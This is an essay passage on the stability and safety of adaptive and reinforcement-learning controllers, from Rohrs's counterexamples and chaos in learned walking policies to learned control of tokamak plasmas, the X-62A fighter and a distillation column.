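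Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data, so they reconstructed the events from the radio transcript. In a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96, they represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the wing control surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive, with the adaptive gains oscillating. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure.

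They conclude from this that all the X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers, but one simulated failure is not enough evidence for that. They assumed the 80 per cent, and they largely leave out the human factors in the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and puts more weight on the electrical and instrument failures that misled the pilot, and on the design of the interface between pilot and aircraft. The aircraft was already out of control before the MH-96 adaptive controller began to oscillate, so the controller was not the only cause of the accident, but it removed the remaining chance of recovery.

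### Rohrs's examples

After the accident, researchers worked to prove that adaptive controllers were stable, and by about 1980 they had done so for several designs. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then showed that such a controller could fail if the plant differed slightly from the model used in the proof.

Their model was a plant whose output y changes at the rate −y + 2u. The controller was

u = kᵣ r − k y

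where r is the command. The adaptive law adjusted both gains to make y follow a reference model, a simulated system with the desired response. If e is the difference between y and the reference, k changes at the rate g·e·y and kᵣ at the rate −g·e·r, where g sets the speed of adaptation. In the model, every positive k gives a stable loop. The actual plant also had a lag of about 0.13 seconds, small compared with its response time of 1 second. With the lag, the loop is unstable for any k above 17.

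A small disturbance is enough to take k there. If the command is constant and y oscillates slightly around its target, the gain kᵣ stops changing on average only when e averages zero. The average of e·y is then the mean square of the oscillation, which is positive, so k keeps rising. With g = 1 and a steady oscillation of amplitude 0.1, k rises by 0.005 a second. It climbs from its ideal value of 1 to 17 in just under an hour, and the tracking looks normal for most of that time.

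Fast commands could also make the law adjust the gains in the wrong direction. When a command oscillates at about 2.6 cycles a second, the lag inverts the plant's response, so y falls when the action rises.

The proofs were correct, but they assumed a plant without the lag. Adaptation made this omission dangerous, since a fixed controller with k = 1 would have been stable with or without the lag.

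### Repairs to the adaptive laws

Vernade and colleagues list the main remedies. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise, which would end the slow drift in Rohrs's example. Projection keeps each gain within a range chosen in advance, for instance k below 10. Leakage constantly pulls the gains back towards preset values, and normalisation scales down the updates when the signals are large. Leakage and projection keep the gains bounded, but they may leave tracking errors whose size depends on unknown properties of the plant. Some recent designs make those errors as small as the engineer likes.

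Actuator limits needed separate treatment because, when a control surface is at its limit, part of the error comes from the limit itself, and a controller that adapts to that part adjusts itself wrongly. The redesigned X-15 controller calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019), Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to surfaces that are limited in both how far and how fast they can move. They also showed that earlier adaptive controllers, whose stability proofs ignored the limits, could become unstable when the limits applied.

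*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) says that adaptive control began as a search for better performance and turned towards stability after "sobering lessons". A reinforcement learning algorithm that updates its policy while running on the machine has an outer loop similar to an adaptive controller's, usually with far more parameters and without the precautions that adaptive control takes to ensure stability.

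### Learning inside a certified region

The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues lets a policy learn on the plant but confines both the policy and the experiments to a region where stability is certified. They split the dynamics into a known model and an unknown error, and describe the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty for every state and action. The uncertainty shrinks near measurements. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

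1. Use the statistical model to find the range of possible next states from each point on a grid of states.
2. Find the largest level set of a Lyapunov function V in which V falls even in the worst case, with an extra margin for the gaps between grid points. With high probability, this set lies inside the true region of attraction.
3. Among the states and actions in the set that cannot lead out of it, pick the one with the most uncertain outcome. Drive the plant there with the current policy and take a measurement.
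4. Add the measurement to the statistical model.
5. Adjust the policy to lower the cost, with a penalty wherever V might not fall, and certify it again. If the region has shrunk, the previous policy is still available.

An example with one state, x, shows why the certified region grows. Suppose the target is x = 0, V is the distance |x|, and the model predicts a next state of 0.8x with an error of at most 0.1x². For positive x, the distance must fall when 0.8x + 0.1x² < x, so the region extends to x = 2. If measurements inside the region halve the uncertainty everywhere, it extends to x = 4, even though the plant has never gone beyond x = 2.

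This extrapolation is valid only under certain assumptions. The plant must be deterministic, and neither its dynamics nor the policy may change abruptly between nearby states. The true dynamics must lie within the model's margins at all states and actions at once, with the stated probability. The learner must also start with a Lyapunov function and a policy that already stabilises some small region. The hardness results show that meeting this last requirement can take a great deal of data, so the method improves a working controller but does not remove the need to find one first.

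Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with a weak motor. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the policy, a small neural network, performed much better and had a larger certified region, and the pendulum never fell. To learn faster, they used narrower margins than the theory requires. The narrower margins hold with high probability at each state separately, so one is more likely to fail somewhere in the region. They also used the policy's estimated discounted cost as V. Discounting can make this cost rise, but the algorithm checks directly that V decreases, so a bad V would shrink the certified region without invalidating the certificate.

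The grid limits the method to small plants. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a controller that plans several steps ahead, bounds the possible trajectories and accepts a plan only if it ends in a set known to be safe, so that a safe action always remains available. The tests were also on small systems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart.

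*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) relaxes the earlier assumption of deterministic dynamics. Its method allows for random disturbances and needs no prior model of the plant. From repeated runs, it estimates where the state will be under each candidate controller, how likely the state is to be safe, and how likely the run is to end where the operator can reset the plant. It tries a new controller only if cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough. The method still needs smooth dynamics, one controller known to be safe, and a way to reset the plant, which a chemical reactor may not have once an irreversible reaction has begun.

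The guarantee bounds only the probability that the system is outside the safe region at any single moment. If that probability is 1 per cent throughout, many more than 1 per cent of runs could leave the region at some point, because different runs may leave it at different times. The experiments used a simulated system with two state variables.

### A fixed policy above an adaptive controller

Another way to limit the risk is to let only a small part of the controller adapt. Vernade and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained a policy with SAC for a million steps and froze it. After 200,000 steps of operation, they halved the damping in all six joints, as fresh lubricant might. The frozen policy's performance dropped sharply because it commanded torques suited to the original damping.

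In their alternative, the SAC policy chooses target angles for the joints and a simple low-level controller turns these into torques. The way the robot should run has not changed, so the same target angles remain useful. In a simplified model of a joint with angle θ, the motion follows

θ″ + (2ζω − k)θ′ + ω²θ = remaining control action

where θ′ and θ″ are the joint's velocity and acceleration, 2ζω is its natural damping and k is the gain on velocity. When the natural damping falls to ζω, setting k to −ζω restores the original behaviour. Only this gain needs to adapt. The adaptive law compares each joint's motion with a reference model, which Vernade and colleagues fitted to 200,000 steps recorded before the change.

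After the friction changed, the robot did only slightly better with a fixed low-level controller than with SAC alone, but it ran well again with the adaptive one. The experiment measured reward after one kind of change in one simulated robot and did not compare this approach with continuing to train the SAC policy.

The stability theory of adaptive control doesn't carry over to this robot either. The linear reference model cannot reproduce the robot's feet hitting and leaving the ground, so the tracking error soon became too large to be useful. Vernade and colleagues therefore restarted the reference model from the robot's actual state at every step, which gave up the theoretical guarantees. They also limited the range of the gain and set the adaptation step to one ten-millionth, because larger steps could make the robot unstable.

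## What do stability tests of high-scoring controllers find?

Most experiments on learned control, including the one with the adaptive HalfCheetah, report how much reward the controller earned. A few studies take policies that already score well and examine how the closed-loop system behaves over time. They find that many walking and running policies amplify tiny differences in the starting state, and that some controllers with good average scores never settle at their target in some runs. Neither finding alone shows that a machine would violate a constraint.

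### How fast nearby motions separate

Start two copies of the same closed loop in almost the same state, and let δ(t) be the distance between them after t steps. The largest Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which this distance grows:

λ = (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)), for a tiny δ(0) and a very long t

A small difference therefore changes by a factor of about e^(λt) in t steps. The Lyapunov exponent λ is a measured rate and, unlike a Lyapunov function, does not prove stability. For the toy car with a correction factor of 8, differences halve every second, so λ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

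A plant with a single state s shows how strongly the exponent can depend on the policy. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, use it as an example:

s(t+1) = (1 − s(t)) × a(t), with the policy a(t) = θ × s(t)

At θ = 2.5 the state settles at 0.6 and small errors there halve at every step, so λ is again −0.69. At θ = 4 a state that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range but almost never settles. Small differences double at every step on average, so λ is +0.69. Two runs that start at 0.9 and 0.9001 are at 1.00 and 0.59 after 12 steps. This motion is chaotic, meaning that it follows a fixed rule and stays bounded while small differences grow exponentially.

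A plant with n state variables has n exponents, one for each independent direction. Their sum gives the growth rate of the volume of a small cloud of neighbouring states. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest exponent and the sum to sort closed loops into three cases:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Case | Neighbouring states |
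|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate, but stay in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate exponentially |

The table works as a guide, but it has exceptions. The plant above has only one exponent, so at θ = 4 both columns are positive and it would count as unstable under the table's criteria, even though s stays between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues also point out that an unstable equilibrium has a positive exponent without chaos.

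A machine can also have a negative exponent and never settle at its target. With a correction factor of 40, the toy car keeps swinging around its target speed, with the throttle always at one limit or the other. A throttle at its limit does not respond to small differences in speed, so a small difference between two such cars shrinks by a tenth every second and λ is −0.11. The two cars would swing in step forever.

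### Chaos in walking and running policies

Young and Pugeault trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks, using three random seeds. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the plant and trains the policy on the model's predictions. Three tasks are simple: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and a robot like HalfCheetah has to run. The trained policies scored far better than a controller that did nothing.

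To measure the exponents, Young and Pugeault started each policy from 20 states, displaced the plant by 0.0001 along each state variable in turn, and followed the displacements for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, the method made the displacements perpendicular and small again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth.

On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic, with exponents of 0.015 to 0.033 per step. All three methods were chaotic on the four walking, standing and running tasks. Without any control, the exponents were about zero, so the policies caused the chaos.

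Dreamer V3's walking policy had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.161, meaning that a small difference in state doubles about every 4.3 steps. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps. Yet the policy averaged 949 points out of 1,000. The standing policy averaged 973, with a slightly higher exponent.

Young and Pugeault also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative for every method on the simple tasks, so the reward stays steady even when Dreamer V3 moves the pole chaotically. On the other four tasks, the reward was chaotic too. One SAC walking policy had a high average reward, but a small displacement at the start could lower its total reward considerably, depending on the exact size of the displacement.

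They then added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. The learned model predicts three possible futures from the same state, and the policy loses reward when these spread apart. Afterwards they tested the policies with random noise on every measurement:

| Task | Exponent without → with penalty | Return without → with penalty | Return under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up the pole | 0.015 → 0.024 | 781 → 866 | Improved |
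| Walker stands | 0.169 → 0.065 | 973 → 962 | Similar |
| Walker walks | 0.161 → 0.141 | 949 → 951 | Improved |
| Cheetah runs | 0.034 → 0.028 | 738 → 675 | Similar |

In this table, the exponent is a poor guide to noise tolerance. The standing policy's exponent fell by more than half, but its return under noise did not improve. The swing-up policy tolerated noise better even though its exponent rose. One likely reason is that the exponent measures how fast extremely small errors grow or shrink, whereas the noise was often large. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each task had only three seeds.

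### When the return becomes a fractal

Chaos can make the return change abruptly with the starting state. A displacement δ grows to about δe^(λt) after t steps, while the return gives that step a weight of γᵗ. The step therefore changes the return by roughly

δ × (γe^λ)ᵗ

If λ is below −ln γ, the bracket is less than 1, later steps matter less and less, and the total change is proportional to δ. If λ is above −ln γ, the effect grows until the two runs are as far apart as the plant allows, which takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The weight at that step is γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ), and this simplifies to

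δ^p, with p = −ln γ / λ

Wang and colleagues prove that the change in the return is at most a constant times this quantity.

For γ = 0.99, the threshold exponent is 0.01. The walking policy's exponent is 0.161, which gives p = 0.062, so making the displacement 1,000 times smaller lowers the bound by only about 35 per cent. A graph of the return can then be a fractal, jagged at every magnification. The same bound applies to small changes in the policy's parameters, so a tiny training update may change the return drastically, and there may be no gradient for the learning algorithm to follow.

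In the example with the single state s, Wang and colleagues plotted the return for θ between 3.3 and 3.9. The graph became more jagged as they raised the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.99. A discount factor close to 1 helps make the optimal policy stable, but it also makes the return harder to optimise wherever the motion is chaotic.

The return does not have to be this rough. A constant cost, for example, gives a smooth return however the plant moves. Dreamer V3's balanced pole is a milder case, because its chaotic motions all earn nearly the same reward. Wang and colleagues also note that the return is always smooth over a finite run with smooth dynamics. It can still be so steep that being smooth makes little difference in practice.

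### Fine-tuning for predictability

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, attribute much of the chaos to rewards that do not constrain part of the machine's state. The reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy gains little reward by bringing the arms and legs back to a particular motion after a disturbance.

Their method starts from a finished policy. It runs the policy from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each and keeps the run with the highest total reward as a reference. At every step of the fine-tuning, the algorithm finds the point on the reference closest to the robot's current observation and takes the next point on the reference as the target. If d is the distance between the robot's next observation and this target, the new reward is

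1 / (1 + 5.67d²)

This is 1 when the robot hits the target exactly and 0.15 when d is 1. The original reward plays no further part.

| Policy and task | Exponent before → after | Return before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, walker walks | 0.066 → 0.005 | 976 → 974 |
| SAC, walker runs | 0.084 → 0.011 | 759 → 735 |
| SAC, humanoid walks | 0.192 → 0.003 | 920 → 940 |
| SAC, humanoid runs | 0.206 → 0.004 | 282 → 346 |
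| PPO, walker walks | 0.046 → 0.053 | 961 → 904 |
| PPO, humanoid walks | 0.012 → 0.005 | 28 → 4 |

For SAC, fine-tuning cut the Lyapunov exponent λ by a factor of 8 to 56 with little or no loss of reward. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as the horizon beyond which state predictions become meaningless. For the walking humanoid, this horizon rose from 5 steps to about 290.

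PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at best, much less than the roughly tenfold reduction that the paper's summary reports for both algorithms. On the walking task, PPO's return dropped by 6 per cent and its exponent rose slightly, though by less than the uncertainty.

PPO had also never learned to make the humanoid walk. Its failed policy had an exponent of 0.012, compared with 0.192 for the SAC policy that did walk. A humanoid that has collapsed and lies still would be very predictable, so a low exponent is little evidence of a good controller unless the robot is also doing its task.

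Young and Pugeault also caution that the robot may not return to the reference from a very different starting state, and that the best-scoring run may pass through states that are hard to control. They add that the method compares observations, which may miss part of the robot's state.

### A gait that never comes to rest

Every exponent for the fine-tuned policies was still slightly positive, but this is weak evidence that chaos remains. A walking robot can at best converge to a periodic orbit, a cycle of states that repeats with every stride, rather than to an equilibrium.

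Suppose two robots walk with the same gait, but one is a tenth of a cycle behind. If a joint swings 1 radian to either side, the difference between the two robots' joint angles reaches 0.62 radians in every cycle and never shrinks, even though both robots are walking normally. A push that only delays a robot leaves this kind of difference, so the largest Lyapunov exponent of a stable gait is about zero unless a clock in the controller brings the robot back on schedule. GIFT's reward has no clock, because it always uses the nearest point on the reference. An exponent of 0.0034 over 1,000 steps means that the difference grew 30-fold in total, which brief growth early in the run could also produce.

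A more suitable test compares the robot's state at the same moment of each stride, such as when a foot lands. A periodic gait then becomes a single point, and the test checks whether the states at successive landings approach it. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* tracked the error at each landing for a policy that controls the Unitree G1 humanoid. Starting from standing still, the robot converged to its periodic gait. The test covered a single policy, whose reward was designed to make the robot converge.

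*Chasing Stability* (2025) applied a similar reward to running. In simulation, the policy approached its running orbit even though its reference motions included no transitions. On a real G1 outdoors, it kept running at high speed through various disturbances. These runs are evidence of recovery on hardware, but they don't measure a Lyapunov exponent, because nobody can start a real humanoid twice from states that differ by only 0.0001.

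Other gaits stay within a limited set of states without repeating exactly. Gillen, Ozmen and Byl (2021), in *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, estimated the dimension of the set of states a simulated walker moves through. This dimension is one for a periodic gait. It was about six for a pretrained SAC policy, and fine-tuning with a reward for simpler motion reduced it to about four, with little change in average return.

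### Unpredictable motion and dangerous motion

Bounded chaos may never break a limit. Suppose the state s in the earlier example must stay between 0 and 1. At θ = 4 it always does. At θ = 4.00001, s jumps above 1 whenever it comes within 0.0008 of 0.5, and then diverges. This happens after about 1,000 steps on average, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. The exponent before the escape is almost the same as at θ = 4, so an engineer cannot use it to tell a loop that stays within its limits forever from one that fails in less than a minute. The engineer has to find the range of the motion and compare it with the limits.

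A real robot's behaviour can still be both chaotic and dangerous. Young and Pugeault show a run in which the original SAC humanoid fell over, while the fine-tuned one stayed upright from the same starting position. If tiny differences determine whether a robot falls, one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Young (2026), in *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, calls unpredictability a key reason why learned policies rarely control real systems. Legged robots are a counterexample. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes reinforcement learning as the de facto method for humanoid locomotion, even though analysis of these policies' stability is lacking.

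Counting falls measures the danger more directly. Gillen and colleagues tested pretrained policies for a simulated walker from 300 starting states each, without noise. The simulator ended a run when anything other than a foot touched the ground or a fall was imminent.

| Algorithm | Average return | Runs that ended in a fall | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG (a predecessor of TD3) | 1,432 | 42.7% | 4.0% |
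| PPO | 2,108 | 0% | 0.3% |
| SAC | 2,290 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| TQC (a successor to SAC) | 2,540 | 5.7% | 0% |

The policy with the highest average return fell more often than two lower-scoring policies. Most of these algorithms vary their actions at random during training, but the finished policy always takes its most likely action. Gillen and colleagues fine-tuned the finished policies without random actions, by trying small random changes to the network and moving towards those that scored better. Falls became much rarer except with PPO, where they rose from none to one.

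### Predictable motion that misses the target

A controller can also fail in a completely regular way. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for persistent bad runs on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared deep networks trained with TD3 with very small networks and with short formulas. Engineers often prefer formulas because a person can read them. One formula from earlier work computes the torque from the angle φ, measured from upright, and the angular velocity ω:

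torque = −7.08 sin φ − (13.39 sin φ + 3.12ω) / cos φ + 0.27

The outcome depended on how the simulator computes motion. In each time step of 0.05 seconds, the training simulator updates the pendulum's velocity and then moves the pendulum at the new velocity, whereas a scheme called explicit Euler moves it at the old velocity. The two methods agree as the steps become very small, but at 0.05 seconds explicit Euler adds energy. Small swings of an uncontrolled, hanging pendulum grow by about 1.9 per cent a step under explicit Euler but stay bounded in the training simulator.

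| Controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, explicit Euler | Worst run found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |

The averages cover 100 runs of 200 steps each, while the worst runs lasted 1,000 steps. A controller loses almost no reward per step once the pendulum has settled upright, so the longer runs explain little of the gap between average and worst returns. The formula and the deep network perform equally well by average return in the training simulator, but the search for bad runs and the change of scheme both show a difference between them.

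Cyranka and colleagues traced the formula's losses to periodic orbits in which the pendulum keeps moving and never settles upright. They proved that such orbits exist under explicit Euler with a step of 0.05 seconds, and under the training scheme with steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds. These smaller steps follow the real physics more closely than 0.05 does, so a crude simulator is not the only possible cause. But the controller acts once per step, so a smaller step also changes the control rate.

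### How a computer proves that an orbit exists

A simulated orbit may appear to repeat only because of rounding. To rule this out, Cyranka and colleagues write the orbit as a system of equations, G(X) = 0, where X lists all its states. The equations require each state to equal the simulator's update of the previous one, and the update of the last state to equal the first, apart from full turns of the pendulum.

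Newton's method supplies an approximate solution X̄. The proof then considers the map

T(X) = X − A × G(X)

where A is approximately the inverse of the derivative of G. If A is invertible, any point that T leaves in place solves G(X) = 0 exactly. The computer has to show that T brings points within a distance r of X̄ closer together and does not move X̄ itself too far. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one solution within that distance.

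The same argument works for a single number. Suppose G(x) = x² − 2, the approximate solution is 1.414, A = 0.3536 and r = 0.01. T moves 1.414 by 0.000214 and shrinks the distance between any two points within 0.01 of 1.414 to less than 0.8 per cent of its original size. An exact solution must therefore lie within 0.000214/(1 − 0.008), or about 0.00022, of 1.414, as the square root of 2 does.

For the pendulum, the computer replaces every number with a small interval certain to contain it, so rounding cannot invalidate the proof that the orbit exists. In simulation, some ordinary starting states end up oscillating, which is evidence, though not proof, that the orbit attracts other motions.

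A different formula had one of the worst results. It scored −9,870 over 1,000 steps in the training simulator, which is the penalty for hanging straight down throughout. The formula gives zero torque when the pendulum hangs at rest, so the pendulum never begins to swing. But near the bottom, the formula applies torque in the direction of motion, so even a tiny disturbance would start a growing swing. Noise on a real machine would therefore prevent this failure, but it would not move a pendulum out of an orbit that attracts nearby states.

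The deep network also had a periodic orbit on the task with the cart, but a fairly harmless one in which the pole stays nearly upright and oscillates slightly. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the time step, the same network's average reward per step barely changed, but their search found much worse runs in which the cart kept accelerating. They had turned off the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track. On a real track, the cart would have hit the end.

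On both tasks, the deep networks were more robust than the small networks and the formulas, so a formula's readability is no evidence of its stability. But the formulas were fitted to learned policies, and the comparison did not include conventionally designed controllers.

### Recent tests of convergence

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, looked for false endpoints, which are places other than the goal where runs end up. They simulated pretrained policies from many starting states and counted where the runs finished. They found no false endpoints for a car climbing out of a valley or for a pendulum. For a simulated lunar lander, 3.9 times as many runs finished at the false endpoints combined as at the most common endpoint in the goal region, and runs restarted from the false endpoints did not escape.

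Nasir and Zenati call the lander policy "demonstrably unsafe", which goes beyond their evidence. They varied only the lander's starting position and set its six other state variables to zero. Runs that loop without landing fail the task, but the count does not show how many runs crash.

Their pendulum result shows that an exponent can make a controller look less stable than it was in simulation. Every simulated run reached the top, but the largest exponent near it was 0.716 over 20 steps, which allows the difference between two runs to grow by a factor of about 1.6 million. Two runs would have to start within 0.00000003 of each other to guarantee that they end within 0.05.

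Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) report a more favourable result in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*. They trained 48 policies with PPO, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), SAC and TD3 to turn or move a simulated body to a goal. Before testing the policies, they subtracted each network's output at the goal, so that the goal became an equilibrium. They then estimated the closed loop's eigenvalues at the goal and passed a policy only if none exceeded 0.99 in magnitude.

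Thirty-nine policies passed the stability test and nine failed. The failures included all six SAC and TD3 policies for full three-dimensional motion. Before the correction, these six had settled near the goal without reaching it. After the correction, the goal was an unstable equilibrium. The uncorrected policies might be good enough for a machine that only needs to get close to the goal.

For the 39 policies that passed, every sampled run from the tested region converged. The region covered 65 to 88 per cent of the starting states used in training, depending on the task. But one policy had a second equilibrium inside the region, where the body would stay without reaching the goal. Random sampling had missed it because the chance of picking a single point is practically zero.

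Tariq and colleagues also changed the actuators' strength by up to 50 per cent or rotated their axes by up to 40 degrees. They examined 55 of the altered loops closely, and all the sampled runs still converged. These tasks are easier than walking because each action moves the body directly, without inertia. Two of the policies also steered a simulated satellite and a simulated underwater vehicle, which do have inertia, through conventional low-level controllers. In 200 runs on each, none left the region that the team had estimated to be safe to start from.

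## What has happened on real machines?

Learned controllers have held fusion plasmas in place, flown mock dogfights and run part of a chemical plant for about a year. In each case, people or other equipment could overrule the controller. The evidence from real machines comes from fewer runs, under closer supervision, than the evidence from simulation, because researchers can't start a fighter aircraft or a fusion device from hundreds of chosen states and let it fail, as they can with a simulated walker.

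### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for fusion. The plasma can drift into the wall or collapse within milliseconds, so a tokamak cannot run without feedback control.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator and ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller started each plasma before the policy took over. In one run, the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge was about 0.8 centimetres, or 3 per cent of the chamber's half-width. In another, the policy held two plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds.

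Many of these plasmas were stretched vertically, which makes them unstable, so without correction they move up or down into the wall. The policy had to stabilise an unstable plant, which few hardware demonstrations of learned control require. But TCV can hold a plasma for only about three seconds. Although the policy makes about 30,000 decisions in that time, three seconds is too short to reveal the kind of slow drift that discounting can leave uncorrected.

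*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Jaemin Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different danger, tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma loses heat. The policy set the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. A second network estimated how likely tearing was, and the reward favoured high pressure as long as this estimate stayed below a threshold. In effect, the policy avoided an instability by respecting a constraint, so its success depended on the estimate being right. The conventional control system still turned the policy's outputs into coil currents and settings for individual beams.

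The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* reports that the plasma stayed stable in conditions that usually produce tearing, including a scenario planned for the international reactor ITER. It also says the result suggests that the network can "understand" high-level physics, but a set of successful plasma runs cannot establish that. Princeton Engineering (2024) more cautiously called the work a proof of concept and said the first next step was to gather more evidence from DIII-D.

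Princeton researchers have since built a common framework for such experiments, called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with it. A reinforcement learning policy set the commands in only one. In the others, learned models predicted or recognised events in the plasma, and conventional methods determined the response. The tearing controller, for example, redirects one microwave source when the predicted probability of tearing passes 10 per cent and a second when it passes 20 per cent. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) reports a warning time of about 200 milliseconds. Redirecting the microwaves takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so the controller has little time to spare.

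The reinforcement learning policy set the power of beams aimed at the plasma's centre, beams aimed away from it, and microwaves. It had to make the plasma's pressure follow a target and create a layer that holds heat in. One network selected which of three others would act, based on the state of the plasma. The networks took 0.8 milliseconds to compute a command and issued one every 50 milliseconds. Rothstein and colleagues present recordings from a single plasma run and leave the results to a separate publication, so their paper shows that the policy ran on the machine but doesn't establish how well it controlled the plasma.

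Hale writes that the policy took complete control of the heating systems, but a good deal of ordinary software checked its inputs and commands. PACMAN first checks the measurements, such as whether a temperature is positive and whether a reading is recent. If an essential measurement is missing, the policy does not run. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. It then clamps every command between a minimum and a maximum, and lower-level software can still reject the command.

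However, a clamp limits the action, not the state. In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), x would grow without bound from any start above 5 even if every action stayed between −1 and 1. Withholding a command can also do harm. If a sensor fails for ten steps when x is 1, and the action is zero until it recovers, x grows to 6.2 and no permitted action can bring it back. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and propose adding automatic shutdown sequences later.

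Other controllers also kept the plasma in position while the policy adjusted the heating. PACMAN is too slow for the sudden vertical movements that the TCV policy had to prevent. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, is closer to the TCV experiment because it reports tests of a learned controller for the plasma's shape and position on DIII-D in various regimes.

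A power plant would be harder for any of these controllers to run than an experiment that lasts seconds. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, points out that pilot plants will have to run continuously while neutrons probably degrade their sensors and actuators. A policy that worked for a few seconds with healthy hardware has not been tested under those conditions.

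### The X-62A fighter flights

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Machine-learning agents began flying it in December 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023, the agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's announcement of April 2024 describes 21 test flights, with nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour.

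Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agents off. According to the announcement, they never had to do so during the dogfights, but DARPA gave no count of interventions for the programme as a whole. Engineers had also built the aircraft for controllers that might behave unsafely. Its computers can disconnect an experimental controller and restore the ordinary F-16 controls when the aircraft crosses preset limits. The team also began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacking ones.

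A safety pilot could not have prevented every collision. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cover 600 metres in 1.1 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to recognise a mistake and take over. At that range, safety depended on the separation rules, the automatic limits and the other pilot as well as on the agent.

The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, so the flights were not repeated trials of one controller. Changing the software between flights is a sensible way to develop an aircraft, but a safe flight is weaker evidence about the next version than about the one that flew. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agents fought.

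### A distillation column in Japan

The longest run was on a much slower machine, a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. For 35 days in January and February 2022, a reinforcement learning controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa operated the column at a chemical plant then owned by JSR. The controller adjusted valves that operators had set by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked for this part of the process. It had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible.

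Yokogawa and JSR reported that the product met its standards throughout, despite rain and snow that changed the temperature around the column. ENEOS Materials, the plant's new owner, adopted the controller permanently in March 2023, after about a year of operation. Yokogawa reported that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control and that the same policy kept working after a maintenance shutdown.

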